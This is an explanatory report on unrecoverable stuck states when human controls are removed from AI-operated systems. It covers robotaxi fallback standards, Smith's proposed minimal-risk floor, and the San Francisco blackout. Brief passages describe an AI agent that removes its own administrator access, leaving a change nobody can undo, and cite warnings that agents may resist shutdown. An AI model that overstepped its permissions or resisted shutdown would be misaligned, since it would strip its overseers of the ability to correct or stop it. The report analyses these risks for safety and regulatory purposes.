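# Removing human controls from AI systems and the problem of unrecoverable stuck states

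## What are human controls, and when is a system stuck beyond recovery?

A human override is any means by which a person can stop, correct or take over a running system, whatever the system would otherwise do. Examples include a car's brake pedal and the administrator account on an office network. Machines used to have overrides simply because people had to operate them. When an AI operates the machine instead, the manufacturer can leave the override out, and a program with enough privileges can disable it. People don't notice the loss while the system works, but occasionally a system gets into a state it cannot resolve, and someone else has to get it out with whatever controls they still have.

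A driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals could get stuck at a junction during a power cut. If the traffic lights are dark and the driving software finds no manoeuvre that it rates as safe, the car stops at the line. Ordinarily it would query the operator's remote staff, who would look through its cameras and clear it to go, but the link to them could fail too. Traffic would then build up behind the car, and a police officer who opened the door would find only two seats and a screen, with no way to drive it clear.

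This invented case combines details from different sources. Tesla's Cybercab, which Condon's *'A Storm of Cybercabs'* (2026) reported on the streets of Austin in September, has that cabin. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire crews and police, explains that people may have to push the car if, for example, it "does not accelerate after coming to a stop at an intersection". Dark traffic lights have halted driverless cars before. Teslarati's *Waymo scrutinized after self-driving taxis cause traffic jams during SF blackout* reported that a power outage across San Francisco left Waymo taxis standing at unlit junctions and blocking traffic in several parts of the city. Under Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, a car that loses its link flashes its hazard lights rapidly and attempts to pull over at the nearest safe stopping place. The Autopian's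 *The First Responders Guide to the Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes the same rule for the Cybercab. The attempt may fail if the car is at the head of a queue, because it may have nowhere to pull over without first entering the junction that its software will not enter.

Much the same thing can happen in software. A company asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by operating other programs) to tidy up the permissions on its accounts. The agent removes the administrator role from a long list of accounts, including the one it is using. Its next request fails because it no longer has the necessary rights, so it can neither finish the job nor undo it.

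Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far anyone can reverse them, and put changes to access and credentials in the second-worst, "hard to recover", where recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. Exact restoration, on their account, has three requirements: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. The agent in the example may have a perfect log of every role it removed and still lack the authority to return a single one. (Their class for access changes is a judgement. They ran recovery trials on files, Git repositories, databases and browser drafts, and did not test the revocation of access.)

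Worse, the agent may not know which state it is in. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a purchase request that times out, though the purchase may have gone through. If the agent's software releases the money it had reserved, the agent may buy twice, but holding the money indefinitely stops useful work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that rolling everything back to a saved checkpoint can restore a permission that someone deliberately revoked. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

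### Stopping, taking over, and from where

An override may be a stop control, which can only halt the system, or a takeover control, which lets a person operate it, such as a steering wheel or an administrator account. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) illustrates the difference with a car that parks itself. If preschoolers come past, the driver pauses the manoeuvre and lets it resume once they have gone. If the car is about to roll onto the bed of earth around a tree, pausing doesn't help because the car would resume on the same path. The driver instead takes the wheel or changes a setting, for this manoeuvre only, to make the car turn earlier. Herrmann distinguishes these interventions, which leave the system able to carry on, from an emergency stop, which ends the process.

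The police officer at the dark junction has plenty of stop controls. A Cybercab disengages and parks when a cabin door opens and stays open, or when a passenger's seat belt is unbuckled, and Tesla advises responders to block the door so that the car does not start driving itself again. But the car is already standing still, so a stop control has nothing to change. Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* describes an outing on which the broadcaster seems to have encountered both kinds of failure. His first Cybercab sat around the corner from the pickup point while its onboard assistant kept reporting that it was on its way. The second, by his account, drove past his destination and he could not stop it. A stop button would have fixed only the second ride.

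A stop control can prevent a person from taking over. Motional's Nevada plan for first responders describes a driverless Ioniq 5 with a red emergency-stop button and a key that switches the car to manual mode. If someone has pressed the button, anyone who wants to drive the car must first pull it back up.

Where a person has to be to use a control matters as much. Motional wants responders to contact its staff first, but if nobody is available in an emergency, they can drive the car themselves. That makes the key a local control, one that people on the spot can use without the operator's help. A Cybercab's doors are also local controls, but to move the car, Tesla asks responders to request assistance from its remote support team and be ready to show official identification to a camera on the door pillar. The car also needs low-voltage power before anyone can push it. The support team's help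 comes over a remote link, which is one of the things that has failed in the opening case, so a remote control is a poor backup for that failure.

### How people lose controls

Designers can leave out human controls, as Tesla did with the Cybercab. Tesla had no technical need to do this, since it has fitted some of the cars with a steering wheel and pedals for testing.

The system can also disable human controls. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of who should hold the power to interrupt AI agents, discusses an earlier scholar's warning that agents may be "capable of resisting attempts to shut them down." An agent can also remove a control without resisting, as the one that tidied the permissions did when it accidentally closed off an override. The administrator is locked out of the account in either case. Theories of corrigibility, meaning a system's disposition to accept correction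 and to preserve people's ability to impose it, address this kind of loss.

The remaining kind is easier to overlook because the control exists, but the people who need it lack the access, skill or time to use it. The Cybercab has a takeover control of sorts, a virtual joystick on its touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* recounts that two riders found it in September 2026 and neither managed to drive the car with it. A firefighter with permission might also fail. Chemello (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, lists gloves, sweaty or dirty hands and damage to the car among the things that could stop a touchscreen from working. Skill includes knowing what has gone wrong, so Herrmann's driver has to tell whether the car is heading for the tree because a camera is dirty or because the software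 has no category for tree beds, since the remedies differ.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the capacity to intervene in larger systems into components that include the ability to locate the relevant process, the ability to isolate or interrupt it, and the degree to which important functions depend on it. People may have a working off switch but be unable to accept the loss of the functions it would stop, so control can become difficult long before shutdown becomes impossible.

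### A definition by reachability

These losses all remove ways to reach an acceptable state, such as driving normally or standing parked out of everyone's way. We can define A as the set of states from which the system alone can reach an acceptable state. We build A by starting with the acceptable states and repeatedly adding every state from which some action by the system leads into the set, until there are no more to add. B is the set we get if we allow people's actions as well as the system's. B contains all of A, because people can always choose to do nothing.

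A stuck state is any state outside A. An unrecoverable stuck state is also outside B, so no available human action resolves it before serious harm occurs. If designers remove every human action, B shrinks to A, and every state that was in B but not in A becomes unrecoverable, even though the state itself has not changed.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns to act by trial and reward, have long used definitions of this type. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats a state as irrecoverable if it is not yet a safety violation but leads to one whatever actions follow. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) contrasts a patient's dead-end states with rescue states, from which at least one suitable treatment exists at every later step until the patient reaches the good outcome. *Safe Reinforcement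 Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines a safe state as one with at least one action that leads to another safe state. These definitions use a single set of actions, but the question about controls needs one set for the system and another for people. The 2022 paper also assumes that harm follows an irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps, whereas a stuck car can stand at a junction for hours before it causes harm by blocking an ambulance.

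Five states are enough to show the effect on the taxi. The model leaves out tow trucks for the moment.

| State of the car | Way out | In A? | In B, with a steering wheel? | In B, without one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving normally, or parked clear of traffic | None needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting behind a delivery van | The car steers around it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At the dark junction, link working | Remote staff clear it to go | No | Yes | Yes |
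| At the dark junction, link down | Someone on the spot drives it away | No | Yes | No |
| Wrecked in a collision | None | No | No | No |

Removing the wheel takes only one state out of B, the one in the opening case. Removing the remote staff as well takes out the junction with a working link, which leaves B equal to A. Adding a stop button to any version changes no entry in the table, because the vehicle is already stopped at the junction and pressing the button leaves it stopped.

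The two junction rows also differ from the rest because the car can pass from one to the other without anyone doing anything, simply because the link drops. This is an inconvenience if the car has a steering wheel, but if it doesn't, the car has left B without moving.

What a system "can" do here depends on its software as well as on what is physically possible. The taxi's motor works and the road ahead may be empty, so physically the car can cross. It is outside A because its current software will not select that action, and a software update could put it inside. Outcomes are also uncertain in practice, so a real analysis would need to include the probability of an exit as well as whether one exists.

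### Recovery has a deadline

The definition requires that people be able to intervene "before serious harm occurs". Let T be the time they need to notice the problem, reach the system, gain access to it and act, and let D be the time left before serious harm. The state is recoverable only if T is smaller than D. Tesla has a procedure for winching a Cybercab onto a flatbed, with skates under the tyres if the parking brake will not release, so the car at the dark junction is not beyond all human help, and arguably almost no car ever is. But its state is unrecoverable if the tow truck would arrive too late to prevent serious harm.

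The same T can be a nuisance in one place and fatal in another. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who called the police after spending 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars that did not move at a green light. If the cars had stopped on a railway crossing, D would have been the time until the next train arrived.

Something close to this happened in San Diego on November 17, 2026. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a Waymo taxi stranded on a crossing with the gates down and the warning lights flashing. This entry in a register of robot incidents relies only on press reports. The car reversed through the gate arm and broke it, and there is no report that a train hit the car. Software with a stricter rule against hitting barriers would have kept the car on the tracks. *Push for local control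 of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported that transport officials afterwards asked for more "local control". They meant a greater local say in how such cars may operate, rather than manual controls inside the car.

### Three responses

Designers who worry about the states in B but outside A can keep the override. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Texas firefighters have called on federal regulators to require one such override, a steering wheel, in self-driving cars. Keeping the override leaves B as large as it was, provided that somebody who can use it gets there in time.

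Designers can also make the system stop safely, in a state where it can remain. For road vehicles this is called a minimal risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor may halt immediately. The formal standards treat this as one form of fallback, meaning what a person or system does when normal operation cannot continue. In the other form, described in FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), a person takes over the driving, which is not possible in a car without a steering wheel.

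Or they can remove the controls and rely on the system and its remote staff. This assumes that A will grow until the states outside it hardly matter, and that the link to the staff will hold in the few that remain. Removing the controls can be a reasonable choice, because a drunk passenger can grab a wheel meant for a firefighter. If the passenger is in the car every night and the firefighter once in a decade, the wheel could do more harm than it prevents.

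## What must a driverless vehicle do when it cannot continue?

Standards for road vehicles describe what happens when an automated driving system can no longer drive normally. A person or the system performs a fallback, and the vehicle usually ends up standing still in a minimal risk condition. Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It is voluntary and "imposes no requirements", so any obligation has to come from regulators. Manufacturers even assign the levels of automation to their own products, according to what they designed each product to do.

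### From the driving task to the stop

J3016 defines the driving task as everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task on a sustained basis. Often it can do so only in certain conditions, which make up its operational design domain. In one J3016 example, the domain is fully access-controlled freeways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings.

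A malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle triggers a fallback if it prevents the system from driving reliably, as when a radar sensor fails or a tyre bursts. Leaving the domain also triggers one, for example when heavy snow starts to fall. The edge of the domain is not always sharp, because J3016 lets the driving system determine when a change in conditions calls for a fallback. For example, a system that needs visible lane lines can follow a digital map or the car in front through a short stretch of faded lines, and request help only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

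The level of automation determines who acts next.

| Level | Who drives normally | Who performs the fallback | How the fallback ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The system, within its domain | A "fallback-ready user", in the car or at a remote station | The person drives on, or brings the car to a minimal risk condition |
| 4 | The system, within its domain | The system, unless the design lets a person take over and someone does | A minimal risk condition, if nobody takes over |
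| 5 | The system, wherever a typical human driver could manage | The system, with the same exception | A minimal risk condition, if nobody takes over |

At level 3, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests help, so the person has time to respond. The car need not stop, since a driver who takes over at a crash scene may be able to steer around the wreckage and continue. J3016 counts this person as the fallback-ready user even if he has improperly fallen asleep, because the levels describe the role the design gives him rather than how well he performs it.

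A level 4 system cannot rely on a human to take over. In J3016's example, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Even a level 5 car may pull over and wait out conditions that would also stop a human driver, such as a white-out or a flooded road.

J3016 allows manufacturers to leave out takeover controls at levels 4 and 5, and a design may forbid the user from performing the fallback "in order to reduce crash risk". A car with no steering wheel can therefore fit the scheme if its driving system can reach a minimal risk condition. J3016's definition of that condition, like FAME's, requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A note in J3016 adds that its form varies with the failure, the domain and the circumstances. The car may stop in its current path, move out of the active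 lane or drive itself back to the depot.

### When the driving system itself is gone

A severe enough failure leaves no working system to perform the fallback. J3016 covers this case with a "failure mitigation strategy", a function of the vehicle rather than of the driving system, which brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. The same function may activate at level 3 if the fallback-ready user does not respond. For example, if a system that drives in traffic jams asks the person behind the wheel to take over when the jam clears, and the person ignores the request, the car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights.

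When a level 4 car stops in its lane, the driver behind cannot tell whether it has reached a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) sorts such stops by cause. If an axle breaks, the driving system still works and commands the stop, so the car has reached a minimal risk condition, as level 4 requires. If a swarm of insects disables several sensors at once, the paper treats the driving system as incapacitated and classifies the stop as failure mitigation, which does not meet that requirement.

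The consortium wanted cars to park outside the active lane if possible, and otherwise to stop in their path. It noted that J3016 has no acceptance criteria for a minimal risk condition in a given situation, and asked standards bodies to develop criteria for when a car that has failed to park may stop where it is. It also expected designers to keep a stopped car stationary without relying on its power supply. This prevents the car from rolling away, but may make it harder for other people to move.

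### The British and ISO wording

In January, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, defined the term as a state "in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised". By June the definition had become a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or system brings the vehicle "to reduce the risk of a crash". The June definition is stricter about movement, because it requires the vehicle to stop, whereas the January one would have let it keep moving slowly if that was safest. But the June definition is less strict about risk, since stopping in a live lane can reduce the risk of a crash without coming close to minimising it.

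BSI (2023) also defines fallback more broadly, as the process that delivers "the full function of the dynamic driving task" when a driving automation system ceases to operate. The vehicle needs to manoeuvre to a stop only if it cannot complete the trip. The ISO definition that FAME reproduces in its glossary is closer to SAE's. It allows a person to continue driving but requires a driving system to stop the vehicle. Under this definition, stopping is the only fallback for a car that nobody can drive, even remotely.

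None of these definitions ranks pulling onto a hard shoulder above halting at once. FAME's examples, the highway car with a minor sensor fault and the slow shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, show why a fixed ranking would not suit every case. The car can still detect enough of its surroundings to reach the shoulder, and stopping in a fast lane would put it in serious danger. The shuttle might hit someone on its way to the kerb, and its low speed gives other traffic more time to avoid it. The right choice therefore depends on how much the system can still perceive and how fast the surrounding traffic is moving.

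### The manoeuvre

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) covers the minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement between the trigger and the standstill, for light vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5. ISO classifies these manoeuvres by whether the car ends up in a traffic lane or on the road shoulder. This first part of the standard has detailed requirements and tests for only the two simplest, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, which both leave the car in traffic.

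The manoeuvre is meant to stop the car in the safest way possible, even if another way is quicker. The driving system therefore avoids sudden hard braking and keeps looking for ways to lower the risk as it slows down. It may break traffic rules, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. ISO does not cover how a system should detect its own failures and decide to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has no agreed classification of the many possible causes.

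Once the manoeuvre has started, the driving system "cannot automatically return to a normal state". This is a sensible precaution against a faulty system wrongly detecting that it has recovered. But if the car has stopped in a live lane, the rule also puts it in a stuck state, as defined in the previous section, because somebody else has to act even if the fault has cleared. ISO's example state diagram includes manual driving among the states that can follow, but a car without takeover controls cannot enter that state.

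A car can also get stuck without beginning the manoeuvre. ISO treats temporary stops as part of normal driving, provided that the car remains within its domain, and J3016 treats remote assistance as a way of continuing the trip. In one J3016 example, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote employee sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, so no fallback occurs. If the taxi at the dark junction treats its wait for remote staff as this kind of pause, the definitions specify no limit on how long it can wait before a fallback should begin.

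### Smith's argument for a floor

In an essay for the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that J3016's definition has a deeper fault. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with "the type and extent of the system failure", and the system that has failed may be the driving system itself. If a manufacturer designs a driving system that can only stop in its current lane, stopping there is the best it can do and therefore counts as its minimal risk condition. The system then reaches that condition every time it stops. Since a level 4 system differs from a level 3 system in reaching the condition without a person, any system that reliably comes to a stop is level 4 under this definition.

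Level 3 would then be empty. Smith points out that the standard example of level 3 has long been a feature that at least stops the car when the driver fails to take over but doesn't consistently move it to the shoulder. On the reading above, that feature reaches its minimal risk condition without a person, so it also belongs at level 4.

J3016 accepts a stop in the current path as a minimal risk condition for a level 4 car. A defender of J3016 could reply that the level 3 car's stop is failure mitigation and so does not count as a minimal risk condition, but that reply works only if we have already decided which level the car belongs to. J3016 also uses the term inconsistently. According to one note, a level 3 feature may be able to reach a minimal risk condition where there is a clear shoulder but not where there is none, although the car could stop in its lane in both places. Another passage,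 about emergency stop levers for passengers, lists a minimal risk condition and a stop in path as two alternative results. Both passages assume that a minimal risk condition requires more than stopping, but other parts of the document do not, which is much what Smith alleges.

His remedy is to split the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the constraints in its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the same constraints, except those in the driving system.

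The expected condition is the least risky stopped state to which a fully functional driving system could bring this vehicle on this road. The attainable condition is the least risky stopped state that the actual driving system can still reach with whatever faults it now has. A fully functional system could reach every state that the actual one can, so the attainable condition is at best as safe as the expected one. If it is riskier, the driving system has failed.

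Identifying the "least risky" place to stop requires ranking the options. Smith had separately proposed a hierarchy that runs from stopping in place, through narrow shoulders, wide shoulders and parking lots, to the front of a hospital emergency department.

He works through three cases, each with a level 4 system.

If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach a shoulder, however good its driving system is. The system can still stop in the lane, turn on the hazard lights and call for help. That is what is expected of it, and a system that does so has performed correctly.

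A blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle, and the driverless vehicle stops in its lane, which is the best a functional system could do. The limit comes from the surroundings rather than the machinery, but the result is the same.

Suppose a deer strike destroys critical sensors. The engine, wheels and brakes still work and the shoulder is free, but the driving system can no longer tell whether the path to it is clear. Stopping in the lane may well be the best option left, so it is the attainable condition. The expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, because only the driving system prevents the car from getting there. Under J3016 as written, stopping in the lane would qualify as a minimal risk condition, but Smith counts it as a failure.

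Smith does not think that every such failure deserves blame. Safety engineers assume that parts will break, and a manufacturer might reasonably accept that this will happen occasionally. A human driver blinded by the same deer would stop in the lane too, but a manufacturer can add sensors to a car, whereas nobody can redesign human drivers. Smith's distinction between the condition expected of a car and the condition it reaches prevents a designer from lowering the standard by building a worse system. If a car has no adequate backup power supply and loses its main one, the expected condition does not change, and the car fails to meet it. The minimum standard is that a car that can't complete its trip should stop outside any active travel lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. This standard is the same at every level of automation, though people expect the human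 driver to meet it at level 3 and the system to meet it at level 4.

The taxi at the dark junction fails this test. A fully functional system could cross and park on the far side, so the taxi's expected condition is parked out of the lane, but its attainable condition is stopped at the stop line. Under the looser reading of J3016, the same taxi has met every requirement.

Smith himself raises the main difficulty, which is that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. It is unclear, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system, and whether the answer changes if a conventional car would have the same part. The line is harder to draw if a manufacturer designs the whole vehicle around automation and integrates everything closely. J3016 acknowledges that a driving system may share processors or code with other vehicle systems. The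 line is hardest to draw in purpose-built cars without steering wheels, which also need it most. The loophole could reopen here, because a manufacturer that assigns the backup power supply to "the vehicle" could argue that losing that supply lowers the expected condition.

He answers that J3016 already depends on this boundary, since it defines failure mitigation as a function of the vehicle and not of the driving system. That is true, but it only shows that the problem is old. The proposal would need an agreed list of which components belong to the vehicle and which to the driving system, and someone would have to update it as designs change. Still, cases like the deer strike are clear enough even if the boundary is disputed, and the current definition gets those cases wrong.

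After the San Francisco blackout, Smith returned to the subject in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, arguing that a system is properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it awaits remote assistance. If it would simply pause in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", level 3 is arguably the better label. This test also closes the gap left by temporary stops, because it depends on how a competent driver would behave, not on how the software classifies the pause.

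### What the regulations require

Two older regulations apply to particular kinds of vehicle. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function, and requires the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the type approval of fully automated vehicles.

The newest rules are broader. The UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, and they are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system over the whole life of the driving system,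 show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring its performance on the road.

The rules are less specific about the stop itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not the process or the end state. The drafters expect the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. Their examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, exiting the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These look much like Smith's hierarchy of places, but there is no rule about how far up the hierarchy a vehicle must get.

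SAE tried to add something closer to a minimum requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 SAE objected to draft guidance under which features without a human fallback user could meet a lower standard than features with one. SAE wanted both kinds to aim for a stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after the vehicle leaves its domain. This would not have guaranteed such a stop, and it covered only one of the two triggers. A few days later, a document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) recommended dropping an explanation of how the two kinds would handle the fallback, because the working group had not fully explored the differences. The group left the matter to its next phase, whose final drafts are due by January 2029 at the latest, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

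The reporting rules have a similar gap. A manufacturer must report when its driving system needed to reach the condition but failed to. But SAE noted in another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that stops on a railway crossing with its parking brake on could fall outside this reporting duty. Regulators who rely on these reports would learn little about vehicles that stop in dangerous places.

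In a May 2026 draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. Smith had warned in his post on the blackout that J3016's term might change to "mitigated risk condition", which he thought unfortunate. J3016 appears not to have made that change yet. Its latest edition still appears to be the one from April 2021, although ISO lists the joint version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision. The new name is arguably more accurate, since the definition only ever required the risk to be reduced, not minimised. But it drops "minimal", the only word that could support an argument for a minimum standard.

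### After the stop

In J3016, reaching the minimal risk condition "concludes the fallback response", and the scheme sets no time limit for what follows. A car could stand on the shoulder for ten minutes or two days and remain in the same condition, even though the risk to anyone in or near it may change a great deal over that time. The previous section called a state recoverable if people can act before serious harm occurs, but the definition of a minimal risk condition does not depend on whether they can.

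J3016's definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so it doesn't account for an ambulance stuck behind the car or a passenger who falls ill while waiting. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) is slightly wider, since its explanation refers to "a collision or other loss", but it doesn't specify the other losses or who might suffer them. J3016's example of a car that summons emergency assistance suggests that somebody is expected to look after the occupants, but it is only an illustration and creates no duty.

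J3016 is equally vague about who ends the stop. It lists managing emergencies and responding to breakdowns as tasks that a fleet operator's work "may include". In one example, a remote driver takes a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard. In another, a level 5 car waits for a snowstorm to clear. A manufacturer can comply with J3016's vocabulary without providing any of these three ways to end the stop. ISO 23793-1 goes further, with separate clauses on keeping the vehicle at a standstill and on resuming operation after a minimal risk condition.

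The definitions also do not specify what counts as recovery. The car might resume its trip, drive itself to a depot, move ten metres out of the lane under a police officer's direction, or be taken away on a truck. The operator needs the first outcome to get the passenger to her destination, but an ambulance driver stuck behind the car only needs one of the four to happen soon enough.

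## What happened when driverless fleets stopped and could not restart?

Two large robotaxi fleets stopped in traffic within four months of each other. In San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars could still drive, but many stood waiting for remote staff who had fallen behind. On the evening of March 31, 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on the roads in Wuhan. By early September, neither the company nor the Chinese government had explained why.

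### San Francisco: waiting for permission

The San Francisco outage started with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E and cut power to nearly a third of the city. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. This mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and it waits until somebody answers.

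Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, make it possible to reconstruct the day. Waymo (2026) gave its account in January, and the city replied in February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also represents the views of the police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Account |
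|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants climb well above the usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way | SFMTA |
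| 5:28 p.m. | The city first calls Waymo's hotline about the ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Crews leave for a building fire, and the city messages robotaxi companies to avoid the area | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo car that is blocking a fire unit | SFMTA |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service, and the city calls again about the ambulance | Both |
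| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports of cars in the way reach their peak | SFMTA |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city gave no outcome for the patient.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and had 1,593 "stoppage events". The Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, which averaged about two per car. Waymo added that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a car held up at a congested merge can also be counted.

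More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but that figure does not distinguish a car that left after three minutes from one that left after 50. Recoverability, as defined earlier, depends on whether people can act before serious harm occurs, so the length of each stop matters most, and the city does not have that information. Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential, and its representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Staff had to collect at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, though Waymo noted that some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of the way.

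The city's transport agency, SFMTA, found 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff have more urgent work than filing reports during an emergency. It also acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the blackout. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the city documented at least four.

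When remote assistance fails, responders are supposed to call the company. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The surge that delayed the remote assistants also delayed the hotline that was meant to back them up. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. He had done the same in June 2025, after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

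### How a help desk becomes the bottleneck

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of the March hearing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. One assistant can look after many cars if their problems are unrelated, because the cars rarely need help at the same time, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

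The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Suppose 200 cars, none of them faulty, are waiting for 20 assistants, and each request takes three minutes. The assistants clear 20 cars every three minutes, so the last cars get their answers after 30 minutes.

That assumes no new requests arrive in the meantime. Twenty assistants can answer 20/3, or about 6.7, requests a minute. If eight arrive every minute, the queue grows by 1.3 a minute, or 80 an hour, for as long as that demand lasts. If demand then falls to five a minute when 200 cars are waiting, the queue shrinks by only 1.7 cars a minute and takes two hours to empty. A backlog like this may explain why the reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, since cars heading back to the depot would still have met dark junctions.

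Hiring four more assistants would raise capacity to eight requests a minute, which would stop the queue from growing but not shorten it. Halving the number of requests would cut demand to four a minute, well within the original capacity.

Smith, who proposed the stricter minimal risk condition, suggested several ways the problem could be worse than a simple queue. He labelled them as speculation about Waymo, though he had seen requests handled poorly elsewhere in the industry. One possibility is that the assistants reached the cars but the cars accepted none of their recommendations, since remote assistance is advice that the driving software can reject. In the example, if cars reject a third of the answers and have to request help again, each car needs an average of four and a half minutes of staff time, and capacity falls from 6.7 cars a minute to 4.4.

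In the pictures from that Saturday, Smith also noticed some robotaxis blocking others. If an assistant gives a car permission to proceed while it is boxed in behind another waiting car, it still can't move until the one in front does. Staff would have to find the car blocking the rest and deal with it first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. A company that appears to have enough assistants could therefore still leave a junction jammed.

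Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It now gets an internal alert when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quoted Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This puts the dark junction into A, the set of states the car can leave by itself, as defined in the first section.

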